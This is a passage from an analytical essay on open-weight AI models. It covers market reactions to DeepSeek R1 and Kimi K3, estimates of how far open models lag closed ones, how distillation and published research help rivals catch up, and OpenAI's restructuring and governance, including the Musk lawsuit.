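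On the other hand, Lambert notes that catching up is cheaper than inventing something new. If the Chinese labs rely heavily on distilling American models, they are, in Artzi's words, "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp" (*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). In that case, cuts at the leading labs would eventually slow their followers too. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3, so he would expect the followers to slow less.

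Even if every step of this argument is correct, it could be a reason to support open release. Someone who thinks society needs more time to prepare for AGI might welcome a slowdown at the leading labs. Lambert takes roughly this view. He expects free models to spread today's AI through the economy more quickly, while slower progress at the frontier "gives us more time to figure out the hard problems of new capabilities." Ball's argument is a cause for concern only for people who want AGI soon or want today's leading labs to build it.

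People who want to delay AGI for the sake of safety face a harder choice than this suggests. Free models may slow the best-funded labs, but they may also bring more developers close behind those labs, and Bostrom's main worry about openness was this closer competition. The world would have longer to prepare for AGI, but less time between the first dangerous model and the first dangerous model that anyone can download.

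### What happened after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion, then a record one-day loss. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 3%. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match OpenAI's reasoning model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips.

The companies increased their spending. Within two weeks, Google announced plans for about $75 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 and Amazon for about $100 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, around 80% more than their average quarter in 2024. Nvidia's shares had passed their previous peak by the summer.

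The labs' revenue grew too. Nagle and Yue cite estimates that OpenAI's sales were running at $10 billion a year in May 2025 and $12 billion in July. By March 2026, OpenAI said it was on pace for $25 billion that year, against $19 billion for Anthropic, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). These annualized figures project a full year's revenue from recent sales, so they can mislead. AI stocks fell in October 2026 on a report that OpenAI's figure was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

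This is good evidence that a strong free model doesn't automatically reduce investment, but much weaker evidence about the effect of openness itself. R1 was also cheap, Chinese and unexpectedly good at reasoning, and a closed model with those qualities would have alarmed chip investors for the same reasons. Other factors were also pushing spending up. Reasoning models need more computing for each answer, and the day after R1's release OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Nobody can observe how much companies would have spent without R1.

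R1 also hardly tested the first two links of the chain. Open models earned only 4% of OpenRouter's revenue that summer, so closed labs had kept most of their customers without having to cut prices.

### What happened after Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of K3 on July 16, 2026 is the better test because customers were switching in larger numbers by then. South Korean and Taiwanese share indexes closed more than 6% lower and Japanese markets fell 4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An index of chip companies lost about 10% over the week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, but the market analyst Tony Sycamore said estimates of their combined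 value had fallen by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

The fall in chip shares is evidence against critics who say that chip companies gain from free models. If investors had expected money to move from the labs to the chipmakers, those shares should have risen. Investors seem to have feared, as Ball does, that total spending on AI would fall. Chinese chipmakers were an exception, with shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International rising by as much as 5.4%.

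Capital expenditure again continued to grow. In January, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend more than $640 billion in 2026. After their July results the expected total was $720 billion to $745 billion, and by October the top of the range had fallen to $740 billion. Fitzgerald attributes a cut at Microsoft to late deliveries of computing capacity, not to weaker demand. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. But they order chips and start building data centers long before they finish paying for them, so most of this spending probably reflects decisions made before K3.

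Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at about $50 billion a year through October and November. That was 20% below what the company had hoped for, and it was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Insiders mostly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, but that model came out only in November, so it probably doesn't fully explain why growth stopped. Customers moving some of their work to open models may be part of the reason, but the available figures don't distinguish them from customers who preferred Claude.

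Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had expected slightly more, but this was still far above its $965 billion valuation before K3. Anthropic faced the same free models as OpenAI, so those models alone can't explain why only OpenAI had trouble raising money.

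The timing of the market's fall also makes it hard to blame openness. Investors sold shares the day after Moonshot announced K3, but the company did not plan to release the weights until July 27, so investors were reacting to the model's test scores, its price and the promise of open weights. Chip shares had also been volatile for weeks after a long rise. In the following months, Z.ai and Meta released strong open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic launched new closed ones, so K3's effect becomes harder to trace over time.

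## How far open release helps rivals catch up

A lab that stops sharing its work gains little if rivals would match it within months anyway, but it could gain a long lead if they depend on what it shares. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so the time open-weight developers take to match those models gives a rough idea of how much protection secrecy offers. Recent estimates of this capability lag range from about three to ten months.

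### Measuring the lag

Most researchers measure the lag by combining the results of many tests into one score for each model, then finding when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no open model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

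The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so it is lowest for each open model on launch day. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. To allow for chance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

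Other researchers measure the length of the tasks a model can finish. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

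Mozilla also found that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But such trends can easily break down. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that same day.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most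 of 2025.

Two more estimates are less favorable to open models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, divided scores on each of 17 tests into steps of about five percentage points and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each step to when an open model did. The lag was much longer on tests with private questions than on tests with public questions.

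| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 tests, 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

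### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far behind an open model is depend heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in June 2026. The same model was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tests and seven months behind on its long ones. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

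Private tests tend to show a longer lag because developers can't train on the questions. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models from about two months earlier, not eight. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of published competition maths problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

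Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host may run a model slightly badly, lowering its score. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, which the LessWrong analysis counted as a private test, and this could have raised its models' scores. Even so, private tests are the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, and their results suggest that the lag in general ability in the first half of 2026 was closer to eight months than four.

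Some estimates compare countries instead of open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open models are Chinese, but only the comparison by country includes closed Chinese models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that K3 had cut the general lag to about three to five months, from a debated six to nine. But the LessWrong analysis found that the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Epoch's average lag also rose, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

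Old tests can make the gap appear to close, because models near full marks have little room to improve while followers' scores catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses different tests for each era to address this. By that method, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models by then.

### What the tests miss

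A single score hides large differences between skills. Mozilla reports that K3 led at building web pages. In expert-graded professional work, however, it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5 about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Closed labs also have more paying customers whose complaints can guide improvements, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these labs could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback.

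Open models can cost much less to run, so their lag in ability per attempt may overstate the lag in what people can do with them. AISI calculated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for each one with the stronger.

### How rivals learn from papers and weights

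Rivals with far fewer chips can come close to matching a leading lab's models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. Moonshot could have made up for having less computation with published research, other companies' weights and code, distillation, experienced staff or its own discoveries, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

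Published papers clearly matter over the long run, since every leading language model builds on the transformer. Their effect on how far rivals lag today is harder to see. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 still matched the preview version of o1 in 130 days. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it. A lab can't hide that a capability is possible if it sells a product that has it.

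Epoch doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, but they would need few experiments of their own if copying were enough. A follower that learns a new method on launch day also needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving.

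Released weights help rivals catch up faster, because anyone who downloads them has the model at once. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, so downloads alone can only bring a rival up to the level of the best open model. That may save a start-up years of work, but a frontier lab gains little from the weights themselves.

Frontier labs can still use the ideas that come with open models. DeepSeek published its memory-saving attention design and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and closed labs are as free to use them as Moonshot was. Epoch notes that large labs still follow the academic literature, and that copying a rival is easiest when its model is open. Closed labs rarely disclose what they borrow, so outsiders can't measure how much they benefit. In principle, closed labs have the advantage because they can read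 open labs' papers while keeping their own research private.

### How much distillation contributes

Of these channels, distillation has the best-documented effect, and it doesn't depend on open release. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

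Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to have had a noticeable effect. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly through MiniMax. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of similar material for its Olmo 3 model. He still doesn't think distillation was crucial to these labs' progress, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

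Distillation can teach a small model a narrow skill well without giving it its teacher's broader knowledge. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. One with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on a set of maths problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A version with 32 billion weights reached 62.1% on the science questions. From this and a few other cases, Epoch roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of general ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less.

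Training on another model's answers may save rivals less than it used to. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains that these answers help most at an early stage, when a model learns to imitate worked examples. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Labs now put much more computing into this later stage. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably came out too late to help with K3 or GLM-5.2. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much if they lost access to frontier models.

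Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives distillation more credit. It argues that even if distillation accounts for a small part of a Chinese model's ability, it accounts for a meaningful part of its lead over American open models, because the last step to the frontier is the most expensive. Both views can be right, since a method that adds little to a model's total ability can still decide which of two similar models is better.

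### Staff and independent discoveries

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if their old employer publishes nothing. Meta, which recruited heavily from the leading labs in 2025, is the clearest recent example. Its closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open model that month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about the same as Muse Spark two months earlier. The margins of error overlap, and Meta also had far more computing power than Moonshot, so the new staff can't account for all of the difference. But Meta got closer to the frontier than the open labs did, and it didn't need anyone else's weights to do so.

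Few labs can afford to hire researchers away from the leading ones. Epoch puts the pay of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some people leave the leading labs for poorer ones, such as France's Mistral, but higher pay mostly draws people to the leading labs.

Of these channels, only a rival's own discoveries could take it past the leader. A shortage of chips encourages a lab to look for ways to use less computing power, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done. However, testing a new idea at full scale also takes chips, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have ample computing power, developed the transformer and the first reasoning models. It concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in who can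 compete at the frontier. If so, a lab that wants to stay ahead probably gains more from extra chips than from withholding papers.

### What closed labs withhold

Frontier labs have been publishing less for years. In ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, a discussion held after GPT-4 Turbo launched in November 2023, a speaker called work at the large labs "closed-door research" and thought closed models were pulling further ahead. But by Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024.

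Google DeepMind, which had long published more than OpenAI, later tightened its publication rules too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to get approval from more colleagues before publishing. Six months is longer than most estimates of the lag on public tests, so open developers may match a model before they can read how Google built it. Labs also hide more of their models' output. Google soon stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation.

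Secrecy could explain the small rise in Epoch's average lag since 2025, but a growing gap in computing would explain it equally well. Years of reduced publication have not produced a multi-year lead. They may have added a few months, which could still be valuable to a lab that needs the time for safety work, as in Bostrom's example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to build.

### The lag behind unreleased models

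All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available or its scores become public, which may be long after the lab built it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the ChinaTalk discussion, and OpenAI launched it in March 2023. A rival that matched it a year after launch would have been about 19 months behind. The true lag is the measured lag plus the time the closed lab kept its model private, minus the time the open lab kept its own private. Open labs seem to wait less. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

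Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap, because it can score only models with enough public test results. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the lab can use, so withholding the model entirely protects it better than withholding only the weights. The lab can also use the model to speed up its own research, and Epoch thinks this could widen the gap even if each side's share of computing power stays the same.

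For people preparing for misuse, the lag behind public models is often the more useful figure, because it indicates roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as those now on sale. But the lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up. On December 3, Raschka could show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from 93 days earlier, though he couldn't know when an open model would match Claude Fable 5.2, the leader that day. People who worry about a race between labs need to know the lag behind unreleased models, which only the labs and any evaluators they give access to can measure.

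To measure the gap between open and closed models fairly, one evaluator would have to run the same private tests on both, including unreleased models, with the same budget for each attempt. The evaluator would also need to know when each model finished training. Even then, the results would show how far behind the rivals were, but not whether openness had helped them.

To measure how far open release helps rivals, researchers could train the same model twice with equal computing power, once with a published method or distilled data and once without. Ai2 could do this with OLMo, since it controls the whole recipe. Epoch's closest evidence is that Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth as many tokens, but Ai2 made other changes besides adding distilled data. To test the effect of papers, a lab could delay a random half of its strategic papers by six months and compare how soon rivals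 adopted the methods in each half. Closed rivals would have to reveal which methods they used, which would give away some of what they are trying to keep secret.

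## Whether a nonprofit lab can become a product company and keep its mission

If computing power matters more than secrecy at the frontier, a lab that wants to build AGI needs a lot of money. OpenAI says this is why it changed from a nonprofit research lab into a company that sells products. Musk and some former employees think the change took something from the public that OpenAI had no right to sell. Other critics care less about OpenAI's legal form than about whether anyone can still stop its managers.

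### The 2017 talks

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this email and others while he was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to include, but they are still good evidence of what Musk wanted at the time.

OpenAI's need for money became pressing in 2017, when building a program to play the video game Dota 2 took far more computing power than it had expected. That July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, but thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI. The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit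 had been right at first but might not be any longer, a view Brockman and Sutskever shared.

The founders spent much of August and September negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own 50% to 60% of the shares and control the board at first, though he expected his influence to shrink as other investors joined. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." In the same email, they asked Altman why he wanted the chief executive's title so much, and admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising their concerns about control sooner. Musk ended the talks within minutes. He wrote that he would not fund OpenAI again until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he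 was providing "free funding for you to create a startup."

In January 2018 Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit because he thought its duty should be to humanity, but he had found much more interest in investing than in donating. Musk suggested merging OpenAI with Tesla, which the team didn't want, and he left the board in February. That December Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

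None of the four founders seems to have objected to a for-profit company in principle. They fell out over who would control it, which weakens Musk's claim that the change itself was a betrayal.

### The capped-profit company

When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower caps for later investors (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

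OpenAI also said it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. Its first funding round brought in over $100 million, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some technology to pay for AGI, but not if that went against the mission. By 2020, about a year into the plan, OpenAI had decided that investors needed to see revenue before AGI arrived, and it began selling access to GPT-3. Microsoft's investment eventually passed $13 billion, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026).

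### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that issued ordinary shares. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

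The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors got the other 47%. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported.

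Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to help, in this case all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's clause by clause.

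The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company must have the same mission as the foundation. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

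The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control. If the foundation and the company disagree about how much access to research, models and staff the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

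Not for Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and others who opposed the original plan, assessed the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This table condenses the statement's comparison.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
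| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, judging by press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer project that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the Charter |

The conditions don't require openness. California requires OpenAI to publish its Charter and the yearly report, but no research, code or weights. The rule that puts the mission first doesn't cover a decision to keep a model closed in order to sell it, unless the decision also affects safety. The attorneys general therefore protected the mission of benefiting humanity but not the sharing, which OpenAI had once told the tax authorities was central to that mission.

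### OpenAI's case that products serve the mission

OpenAI made its argument most fully in a December 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, which begins by claiming that AGI costs more than donors will give. OpenAI (2024) says it raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion. That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more than any nonprofit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with United Way, which raises $4.6 billion a year.

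When Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Stanford University had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year. A few years of donations on that scale would have covered OpenAI's 2019 estimate of its costs. But Stanford can turn to generations of wealthy graduates, and frontier AI now costs far more than OpenAI foresaw. Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, and no charity has raised anything close to that, so OpenAI is very probably right that donations could not have kept it at the frontier.

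The next premise is that investors would provide the money only if OpenAI gave up its unusual structure. This premise is weaker, because Microsoft had invested billions under the profit caps. By 2024, however, investors were insisting on terms that could let them take their money back with interest if OpenAI didn't simplify its finances. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argues that this might justify removing the caps but not the nonprofit's control. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI conceded in a letter to the state that the nonprofit's oversight had deterred investors too.

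The foundation kept formal control, and the company's value still rose from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion by May 2026, which casts doubt on how much that control deterred investors. They may not have minded the foundation's powers, or may have expected it to use them rarely.

OpenAI's final premise is that humanity gains when OpenAI does well. In December 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. OpenAI says that selling products also taught it how much safety problems differ outside the laboratory. The foundation owns shares, so it has more to give away when the company grows. Altman testified that he could not have got much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit any other way.

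The letter's signatories object that OpenAI's mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it, and quote Brockman saying so in 2019. They add that if the United States needs to reach AGI before China, OpenAI could give its computers, staff and ideas to another American lab. OpenAI's best answer is the argument in its Charter, written before it had any investors, that a lab must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. The signatories doubt that OpenAI is the right lab to lead, citing reports that it rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and broke a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to a safety team.

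A lab at the frontier needs investors because AGI is expensive to build, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay at the frontier. OpenAI would also have to show that the world is safer or better off with it among the leading labs than with only its competitors there, and the attorneys general didn't ask it to prove this.

### The case that private owners took a charity's assets

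OpenAI's critics start from its certificate of incorporation, which says it does not exist for "the private gain of any person." The signers of an April 2025 letter include ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argue that a charity must use donations for the purpose it had when it received them, and that control of OpenAI was essential to that purpose. As an analogy, they imagine a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, in 1943 to fund other good works.

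OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and his former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he hadn't heard of any. This is a good reply to a donor who says OpenAI broke a private agreement with him, but it is less effective against the signatories, who rely on the charity's published purpose rather than on anything it told Musk.

The critics also claim that the nonprofit gave up more than it received. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, points out that the nonprofit used to hold most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and now holds about a quarter of the shares. Whether this was a bad exchange depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose the caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total (OpenAI hasn't published the real figure). If the company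 ended up worth $500 billion, the old nonprofit would have received very little, while the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received $4 trillion, while the foundation's stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, before counting the warrant. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

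In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed its investors and employees. By that forecast, the nonprofit gave up a right worth more than its new shares. OpenAI's first investors may also have been approaching their cap of 100 times their money, though they were probably still some way below it. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* estimates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, they would have reached that multiple at a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI reached in early 2025. This estimate ignores the dilution of their stakes by later investors and a reported rule change that let the cap rise.

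The last part of the charge is that individuals got rich. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Brockman's stake at about $30 billion, and Molo read jurors an entry from his journal about the possibility of making $1 billion. OpenAI's witnesses replied that the charity had become rich too. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, told the court that $60 million had grown into $200 billion, and Daniel Hemel of New York University testified that large nonprofits usually have for-profit affiliates. The size of the charity's gain doesn't show whether it received all it was entitled to.

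Musk is not the best person to make this case, given the terms he asked for in 2017. He also accepts that a nonprofit may own a profit-making company. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether capped profits were compatible with a nonprofit OpenAI, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). His complaint is therefore partly about how much profit investors can take. Not for Private Gain's campaigners are more consistent. They called the 2025 outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission.

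### Who can overrule management

OpenAI's nonprofit board had its strongest legal powers in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman because it had lost confidence in his candor. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees objected, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests defeated the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its mission.

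Some people think a board's legal form matters less than whether its members are independent, well informed and able to withstand the reaction when they use their powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

The events of 2023 are suggestive but not a clean test, because the directors acted over Altman's honesty rather than a particular dangerous product. They might have kept more support if they had given a detailed safety reason. But a future board would face the same difficulty, because employees whose wealth depends on the company's shares can threaten to leave, and a lab can't easily replace them.

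A more obvious weakness of the new structure is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second foundation director to give up the company seat within a year. The foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, so most of its own directors would have to decide whether to dismiss themselves. Not for Private Gain points out that this power means almost nothing if they are loyal mainly to the company. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they might use that vote against a director they consider too cautious. The warrant gives the foundation itself a reason to prefer rapid growth.

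That leaves the safety committee as the strongest check. Kolter testified in May 2026 that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. He is well placed to know, but he is also responsible for the oversight. Part-time directors can't examine a frontier model without their own staff, so the committee's budget may matter as much as its right to halt a release.

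Legal form still matters, even though OpenAI's nonprofit status didn't protect its 2023 board. The two elected attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI only because it was a charity, and they can still act if the foundation's directors neglect the mission. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no equivalent oversight. Its shareholders can sue if the directors neglect its stated purpose, but the public it is meant to benefit can't.

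### Musk v. OpenAI

The trial of Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that didn't fairly belong to them). He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. DW reported that he wanted about $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status.

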